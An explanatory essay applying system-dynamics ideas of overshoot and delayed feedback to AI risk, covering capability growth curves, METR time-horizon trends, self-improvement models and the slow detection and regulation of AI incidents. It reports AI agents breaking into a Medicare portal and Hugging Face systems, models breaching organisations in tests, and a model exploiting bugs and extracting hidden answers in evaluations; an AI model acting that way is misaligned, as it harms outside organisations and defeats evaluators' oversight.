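# Overshoot, delayed feedback and exponential growth: system dynamics in arguments about AI risk

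## System dynamics and The Limits to Growth

System dynamics is a method for studying how quantities affect one another over time through feedback and delay. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it from the 1950s onwards, first for companies and then for cities. The method became famous in 1972, when four other MIT researchers published *The Limits to Growth*, a book about a computer model of the world. Unless the modellers deliberately stopped growth, population and industry in the model rose past what the planet could support and then fell steeply. Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the book's central idea, that a fast-growing system with delayed feedback can pass a safe limit before anyone reacts.

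### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A shower over a bathtub has nearly all the parts of a system dynamics model. The water in the tub is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates. The rates at which the shower fills the tub and the drain empties it are *flows*. A stock changes only through its flows. If ten litres a minute run in and eight run out, the tub gains two litres every minute. Turning the shower down to nine litres a minute slows the filling but doesn't stop it.

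A *balancing loop* is a chain of causes that counteracts a change and pulls a system towards a limit or goal. When a shower feels cold, for example, the bather turns the tap towards hot until the water warms. In a *reinforcing loop*, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Suppose two flats share one hot-water pipe. When one bather turns up the hot tap, the neighbour gets less hot water and turns up the other tap, which chills the first shower again, and this continues until both taps are fully open.

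Overshoot can result from a *delay* between a change and the perception of it, the decision about it or the effect of the response. Suppose a bather wants a shower at 38°C. The water at the tap starts at 18°C, and the bather turns the tap so that the mix warms by half a degree per second, but the water takes twenty seconds to reach the shower head. After 40 seconds the mix at the tap is 38°C, but the water reaching the bather is still 28°C, so the bather keeps turning. After 60 seconds the water feels right and the bather stops, but the mix at the tap has already reached 48°C, so the shower will keep warming to that temperature. The ten-degree error is the speed of the change (half a degree per second) multiplied by the delay (twenty seconds), so turning the tap half as fast would reduce the error to five degrees.

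### Doubling time

Reinforcing loops produce exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by a constant percentage in each period. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) explains this with a bank deposit. At 7 per cent interest, $100 earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest.

The *doubling time* of an exponentially growing quantity depends only on its growth rate, not on its size. A quantity N that grows continuously at rate r has the value N₀e^(rt) after time t. Its doubling time T satisfies e^(rT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. With the rate in per cent, the numerator becomes 69.3, which people round to 70 for easier division, giving the rule of 70. By this rule, a quantity doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth, in ten years at 7 per cent, and in seven years at 10 per cent.

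Exponential growth looks harmless until very late. Meadows and colleagues retold a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and would cover its pond on day 30. On day 25 the lily covers about 3 per cent of the water. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29. A second pond of the same size would give the owner one more day.

### From control engineering to the Club of Rome

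Forrester first worked with feedback in machines. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he worked on automatic control, built the largest digital computer of its time and invented magnetic-core memory before he moved to MIT's management school in 1956. There he explained companies' cycles of hiring and layoffs as overshoot, caused by managers responding too late or too vigorously to changes in sales and inventory.

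In 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei had brought together two years earlier to discuss the world's long-term problems. On the flight home he sketched a model of the world economy and ecosystem, and within weeks he had a working prototype, World2. The Club wanted to sponsor the work, but Forrester preferred to write his own book and left the project to his former student Dennis Meadows, whose team turned the prototype into World3.

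Jørgen Randers came to MIT to study physics but switched after hearing Forrester lecture. In an interview, the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025), he recalled that the Club's members were unimpressed when the team presented its results in 1971. Donella Meadows then proposed a version for ordinary readers and, by Randers's account, wrote it alone; Dennis Meadows, Randers and William Behrens are its other authors. Randers and Dennis Meadows think publishers printed three to four million copies, while American Scientist puts sales at ten million.

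### How World3 works

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It covers 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as one place, with a single average population, one generalized resource and one class of long-lived pollutant. At each step, the computer updates each stock by adding what flowed in and subtracting what flowed out. The new levels then determine the next flows.

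Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. Factories and machines produce output, some of which is more factories and machines. People have children, who grow up and have children. Each loop is opposed by a balancing loop, since capital wears out and people die, but around 1970 the reinforcing loops were much stronger. World population was growing at 2.1 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in 33 years, and industrial output was growing at 7 per cent a year.

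The other sectors slow growth. Industry supplies agriculture with tractors, fertilizer and irrigation, but if population grows faster than the harvest, food per person drops and the death rate rises. Industry also uses up nonrenewable resources. As the best deposits run out, each tonne takes more capital to extract, which leaves less to invest in new factories. Factories and farms both release pollution, which eventually shortens lives and reduces harvests. Rising wealth also lowers the birth rate, because families in richer societies want fewer children, though in the model this change takes a generation or two.

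Much of the model rests on estimates. American Scientist counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 calculate stocks and 21 calculate flows; the rest carry information from one part of the model to another. The model also uses more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. The team had hardly any global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so it assumed that a tenfold rise in pollution would have almost no effect and a hundredfold rise a large one. It defended such guesses by trying several curves and checking whether the model's general behaviour changed, which in this case it did not.

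### The runs

The standard run in The Limits to Growth assumes no important change in human values or in how the world economy works. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, and industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the resources of 1900 are still in the ground. The stock then shrinks quickly, extraction takes up more and more capital, and eventually investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out. The industrial base collapses, along with the farms and hospitals that had come to depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while because so many young people have yet to have children, then falls when lack of food and health care raises the death rate.

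The team ran the model again with twice the resources, in case its original assumption, a 250-year supply at the 1970 rate of use, was too low. In this run, industry grows for longer and releases more pollution than the environment can absorb, and the death rate rises sharply from pollution and hunger. The extra resources are used up within a few more years of growth.

Doubling the stock adds little time because use grows exponentially. If use grows at rate r, a supply that would last S years at today's rate of use lasts only ln(1 + rS) / r years. With growth of 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply runs out in 60 years and a 500-year supply in 76.

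The team went on removing obstacles, and each time the model ran into another.

| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled; recycling cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once the arable land is in use |
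| The same, and yields per hectare doubled | Pollution, because output has quadrupled |
| Perfect birth control in place of the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| Higher yields and perfect birth control together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution at once |

Only deliberate limits on growth changed the pattern, and one limit was not enough. When Meadows and colleagues held population constant from 1975 but let capital grow, industry expanded even faster and then collapsed for lack of resources. Their stabilized run therefore sets births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to depreciation from 1990. It adds six other policies, including recycling, pollution control, longer-lasting machines, soil protection and a shift of spending from goods to services. Population settles slightly above its 1970 level. People live to nearly 70 on average, eat more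 than twice as much as in 1970 and have an average income of about $1,800, which was three times the world average at the time and about equal to the European average.

The Limits to Growth admits that no government could suddenly halt births and investment. In a milder version, couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, and the economy aims to hold output per person at the 1975 level. This world also reaches an equilibrium, though a more crowded and somewhat poorer one. If the same measures start in 2000 instead of 1975, they come too late to prevent food and resource shortages before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the model world uses about as many resources as it would otherwise have used from 1975 to 2100.

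### Scenarios and predictions

*The Limits to Growth* denied that any of these runs was a forecast. Its graphs deliberately omitted vertical scales, and it compared the model to common knowledge about a ball thrown into the air, which will slow, turn and fall, although nobody can predict the exact height or timing without far better data. World3 was meant to show the *behaviour mode*, meaning whether a quantity grows, levels off, swings or collapses. The book also treated the model as valid only up to the point where growth ends, since people would change their habits and institutions once decline set in. Fifty years later Dennis Meadows repeated this to Heinberg (2022), in *Dennis Meadows on the 50th anniversary of the publication*, and said that the team had taken care not to interpret its curves beyond the first major peak.

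Elsewhere the book is less cautious. It states that, without major change in the system, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and its first conclusion calls a sudden and uncontrollable decline the most probable result. American Scientist cited such statements, and the use of the model as a guide to policy, as reasons to hold it to the standards of a forecast. That seems fair, because the book makes a prediction about the shape of the future, which should be tested even though it is conditional. Economists attacked its assumptions from the start, and later researchers compared its curves with the data. Any such test bears mainly on the growth phase, though, because the book expresses the least confidence in the steep decline that people remember from its graphs.

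Meadows, Randers and Meadows thought World3 was too optimistic. In *A Synopsis*, a summary of their 2004 update, they pointed out that the model has no wars, corruption, military spending or nuclear accidents.

### How growth meets a limit

*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) distinguishes four courses that a growing population or economy can take as it nears its *carrying capacity*, the level its environment can support.

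- **Continued growth.** The limit is far away, or it moves outwards faster than the population grows.
- **Levelling off.** Growth slows in good time and the curve flattens below the limit in an S-shape.
- **Oscillation.** The population passes the limit, falls back, and swings around it until it settles. The limit itself suffers no lasting damage.
- **Overshoot and collapse.** The population passes the limit and, while above it, destroys part of what sustained it. It then has to fall to a new and lower limit.

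A growing system can level off if signals that it is nearing its limits arrive promptly, but late signals lead to overshoot. Whether the system then oscillates or collapses depends on the damage done in the meantime. Someone who has made the shower too hot can turn the tap back because the boiler is undamaged. Deer without predators can eat their range so bare that the soil washes away, and the land can then feed fewer deer than before.

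Overshoot means passing a limit unintentionally. The 2004 update gives three causes: something is growing or changing fast, there is a limit beyond which it cannot safely go, and there is a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit or responding to it. It calls the three together "necessary and sufficient" for overshoot at any scale, from one person's hangover to the whole planet. Its examples of delay are a driver who does not notice ice on the road, builders who plan next year's flats by this year's prices, quarrelling bureaucracies, false theories, and momentum.

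Overshoot depends on both speed and delay, as it did in the shower, but under exponential growth the effect of delay compounds. If a quantity doubles every T years and the response comes d years after it passes its limit, it will have reached 2^(d/T) times the limit. Meadows and colleagues noted that some carcinogens take as long as 20 years to cause symptoms. If the release of such a substance grows by 1 per cent a year, it will be about 22 per cent above the danger level when doctors notice; at 7 per cent a year, it will be about four times the danger level. The book also illustrates the point with a driver, who copes easily with the short lag between seeing and braking but would have to go slowly if blindfolded and steering by a passenger's instructions.

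Stopping late also means the harm continues after the decision to stop. In the team's simulation of the insecticide DDT, farmers begin to cut its use in 1970 and stop using it entirely by 2000. The amount of DDT in fish still rises for more than ten years and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

Delay alone is not always enough to cause overshoot. A bather who remembers the right tap setting can use it and wait, and will not be scalded despite the delay. Delay leads to overshoot when people act only on what they can already feel, and Meadows and colleagues believed that political and social institutions almost always do this.

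Writers on AI risk drew mainly on this last group of ideas: overshoot, its three causes, and the danger of waiting for visible harm before responding. In their arguments, AI capability replaces industrial output, and the limit becomes what developers and governments can safely handle. They also borrowed two ideas from the wider field of system dynamics. One is the *leverage point*, a place in a system where a small change can alter the behaviour of the whole. Donella Meadows later listed twelve kinds. The other is *policy resistance*, the tendency of a system's other actors and feedback loops to offset an intervention.

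## Exponential growth: what is growing in AI, and how fast

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike the people, hectares and tonnes in World3, so any estimate of its growth rate depends partly on the measure chosen. Even a good measure may not show what kind of curve the growth follows, and the time left before a limit depends on that curve.

### Four kinds of growth

*Linear* growth adds the same amount in every period: N = N₀ + kt. *Exponential* growth adds the same percentage: N = N₀e^(rt). *Logistic* growth begins almost exponentially but slows as it nears a ceiling K: N = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt)). In *hyperbolic* growth the percentage rises as the quantity grows, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite time t*. Its simplest form is N = N₀ / (1 − t/t*).

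The four curves below all start at 100 and reach 110 after one period. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola becomes infinite in period 11.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Logistic | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 159 | 244 | 483 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 259 | 673 |
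| Hyperbolic | 100 | 110 | 122 | 138 | 183 | 1,100 | – |

After two periods the four values are within 2 per cent of one another, so a small measurement error would make them hard to tell apart. After ten periods the exponential and logistic curves are still only 6 per cent apart, but the hyperbola has grown elevenfold.

A long record doesn't settle the matter either. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). That date has passed, and the population is still finite. Researchers who use hyperbolas generally treat the infinite value as the point where the model stops applying, and claim only that the curve fits for a while before then.

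### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the figures. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people number series and graphs and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. Often two thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 reaches about 22,000 five steps later, so a tenth of the correct value would be 2,200. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the answers.

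Wagenaar and Timmers (1979) found the same bias with duckweed spreading over a pond, much like the lily in *The Limits to Growth*. In March 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans saw the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear, and that people whose error they corrected were more willing to support social distancing.

The bias matters most shortly before a threshold. A model at an eighth of some threshold is three doublings away from it, which takes 21 months if the doubling time is seven months and 12 months if it is four. The experiments show that people misjudge exponential curves, but the answers counted as correct assume that growth continues, so the results are not evidence that a particular trend will stay exponential.

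### The time horizon of AI models

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

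According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The human times come from contractors who, like new hires, start with no knowledge of the project. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do whatever a professional does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

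The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated shorter doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR updated its task suite in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

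The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, first scored a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if the harder tasks went to stronger human experts, a bias the analysis did not test.

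METR fits an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve, arguing that no slowdown has appeared yet and that small differences in the early data would drastically change the curve's ceiling. The exponential therefore describes growth so far well but gives little evidence of where it will end.

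METR's tests also can't reliably measure the best models. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Details of the analysis matter more as models near that limit. When METR (2026) corrected one statistical mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent. Cheating also makes horizons harder to estimate. In METR's (2026) tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers so often that its estimated horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators scored the runs in which it cheated.

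In November 2026 METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. They produced no useful designs for new AI evaluations, in the view of METR's staff, and were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

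### When a straight line is also an exponential

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show the best score rising linearly since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, while time horizons grew exponentially over the same period.

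The two measures are compatible. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's later readings. The ECI behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon, so it rises in a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially.

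Progress in chess is also linear or exponential depending on the measure. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a strength score, and the ratio of two players' strength scores gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year therefore multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year.

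Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good scale for measuring AI capability. To say that capability grows exponentially, one needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

Time horizons have this problem even though hours are a familiar unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks from two to 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would appear to speed up as its time horizon passed through the two-to-30-minute range.

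Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures. If a machine fails once in 10 jobs, then once in 20, then once in 40, its mean time between failures doubles at each step, while its success rate rises only from 90 to 95 to 97.5 per cent. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kind of task tested, not unlimited intelligence.

The choice of scale affects how large an overshoot appears. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a response comes eight months late, the time horizon will have reached four times the limit. On the ECI, the same eight months amount to nine or ten points, which sounds far less alarming even though the models and dates are identical. Defining the limit as a specific capability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network unaided, avoids this dependence on scale, because the date on which a model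 first shows that capability is the same on every scale.

### AI that improves AI

AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. If this reinforcing loop is strong enough, it could make growth faster than exponential. Economists often model it as dA/dt = cA^p, where A is the capability or efficiency of AI. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and hyperbolic when p > 1, because each gain in A then also raises the percentage growth rate.

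The exponent p depends on two opposing effects. Doubling the research workforce multiplies its output by 2^λ, while β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does all the research, the effective workforce grows in proportion to A, so p = 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

For illustration, Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the central estimates in a working paper by Chan and colleagues. With these values, if capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months, the equation predicts infinite capability in under 17 months. But in the growth theory that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, the equation predicts growth slightly slower than exponential, so a forecast of explosive growth can depend on the value of λ, which nobody has measured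 well.

### Delays inside the loop

These equations also assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord instead uses the *generation time*, the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build.

If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations occur before it, so generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite.

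Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in which AI systems take over the work of doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete after four years. If the doubling times instead shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and the series would never be complete.

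The size of each improvement matters much less than the time each generation takes. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Adding the same amount in each generation meets the second condition. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the improvements are.

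Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of things to improve. He finds it plausible that growth will start as an exponential at human speed and become faster than exponential while automation shortens the generation time. It would then settle into a steeper exponential at machine speed and finally level off.

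A rising growth rate does not by itself imply hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a finite date. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay. In their model, an improvement strengthens the AI workforce only when developers deploy it, D months later. The workforce's strength over the next D months therefore depends only on capability levels that AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so growth in that period is finite, and the same holds for each later period. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents the infinite value.

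Growth would still be very fast. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by λ/β in every period of length D. With the values above and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A system at 10 times its starting capability would then reach 100 times after 6.4 months, 10,000 times after 12.7 and 100 million times after 19. The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, and the model includes no physical limit on capability.

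A delay in a balancing loop, like the lag before a shower changes temperature, causes overshoot, whereas a delay in a reinforcing loop slows growth. How much this improves safety depends on how long the delay is compared with the delay in society's response. Removing the infinite value from the growth curve does little for safety by itself, because, as Ord notes, a constant tenfold speed-up with no change in the curve's shape would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

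Observers may also recognise the acceleration late. Li and colleagues considered an ideal observer in the version of their model without a deployment delay. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement adds 1 per cent to capability, the observer needs 130 improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5 per cent error rate. That takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the blow-up. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine improvements, but that takes 17 months and leaves less than two months. Real observers have only model releases and test scores. In Ord's more general analysis, observers cannot confirm or rule out an explosion from any finite stretch of data unless they already know the form of the equation.

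### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The strongest sign of feedback so far comes from inside Anthropic, where METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can hardly check this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

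Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Naam also thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. From company data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 33 to 41 times as long.

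A large gap in level would matter little by itself, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through these figures, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, put the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. At 80 per cent success, however, the same curves put the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Each curve rests on only two points, and both 80 per cent values lie well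 outside the measured range. But the figures suggest that agents are succeeding more often on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which would reconcile OpenAI's report with Naam's.

Reliability matters because a research loop can't run faster than its slowest necessary step. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that required code for running finished models. Humans do the rest, and OpenAI still calls humans central. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgement, and that more research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster.

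Even if METR's estimate is right, doubling the pace once would only shorten the doubling time from seven months to three and a half. Growth would be faster but still exponential. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, AI's gains would have to keep raising the growth rate faster than research problems get harder, without help from larger budgets. The speed-up at Anthropic cannot yet show whether λ exceeds β, because it covers about a year and spending and AI assistance rose together during that time.

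## Delayed feedback in detecting and governing AI harms

Societies correct a dangerous technology through a balancing loop. The technology causes harm, somebody finds out, and developers or governments change how they build or use it. In the shower example, the delay in this loop was a constant twenty seconds, but with AI the delay has several stages, which last anything from hours to years and which different organisations control.

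### Stages of delay

After an AI system does harm, somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to a particular system and disclose it to people who can act. Those people have to decide what to do, the decision has to come into force, and developers have to change their behaviour. Harm decreases only at this last stage, so a prompt decision achieves little if the rule comes into force two years later.

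The average recorded delay in detecting AI harms is probably shorter than the true average. An incident enters the record only after somebody notices it, so the recorded average leaves out the slowest cases, which nobody has noticed yet.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.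 The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

The direct harm was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

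Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, noticed its intruder much faster. Early reports dated the attack to the weekend of 11 July. After later analysis, the company dated the hacking to 9–13 July and counted more than 17,600 hostile actions, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

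It took longer to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to models it was testing, and it said so publicly the next day. On 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI released the report on 26 August, alongside reports from two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

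| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 19 June | 9 July |
| Somebody notices | by day 54 (OpenAI) | about day 2 (Hugging Face) |
| Attribution to OpenAI's models | by day 54 | day 11 |
| Victim learns who did it | day 83 | about day 12 |
| Public learns who did it | day 97 | day 12 |
| Decision | day 144: Australia accepts 18 recommendations | by day 40: OpenAI pauses some training |

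Fewer dates are public for Anthropic's incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later.

The delays in the two OpenAI cases occurred at different stages. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had records of its own agents' activity but didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the victim. A duty to report incidents quickly would shorten only the second delay, because a company has to notice a breach before it can report it.

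OpenAI also missed a warning because it noticed the Medicare breach late. The breach came 20 days before the Hugging Face attack started, but OpenAI found it only in a review of billions of agent runs that it began because of that attack. If OpenAI had noticed the breach before the attack, it would already have known that its agents could break into outside systems. It is uncertain whether it would have acted on such a minor incident.

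### From a decision to a rule in force

Legislation takes much longer than any of these stages. On 24 September, the Australian government announced the Medicare breach and ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet covered, among other things, what AI companies must report, to whom, and above what threshold of seriousness. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

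None of this is a rule yet. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations are for officials to consider reporting deadlines, with no duty or start date. The new laws are expected to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), so they would take effect more than six months after the breach at the earliest.

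The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on its content |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
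| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

More than five years passed between the proposal and the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The technology changed a lot in that time. The original proposal had no rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The law that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

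Not all of this time counts as delay in responding to AI. Parliaments take years to pass most large laws, partly so that those affected can object, and companies need time to comply. But developers kept releasing more capable models throughout.

### How far capability runs ahead

The formula for a late response to exponential growth, 2^(d/T), also applies to safeguards that are permanently out of date. Suppose capability C doubles every T months, so that C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/T), and that safeguards at any moment match the capability of D months earlier, C(t − D). Then

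C(t) / C(t − D) = 2^(t/T) / 2^((t − D)/T) = 2^(D/T).

As long as D and T stay the same, capability is 2^(D/T) times the level the safeguards were built for, even if developers update them continually.

With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2³ = 8. With a doubling time of seven months, it is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. METR's estimates of how quickly time horizons double have mostly fallen between four and seven months. Halving the delay reduces the ratio to its square root, so a six-month delay gives ratios of about 2.8 and 1.8, respectively.

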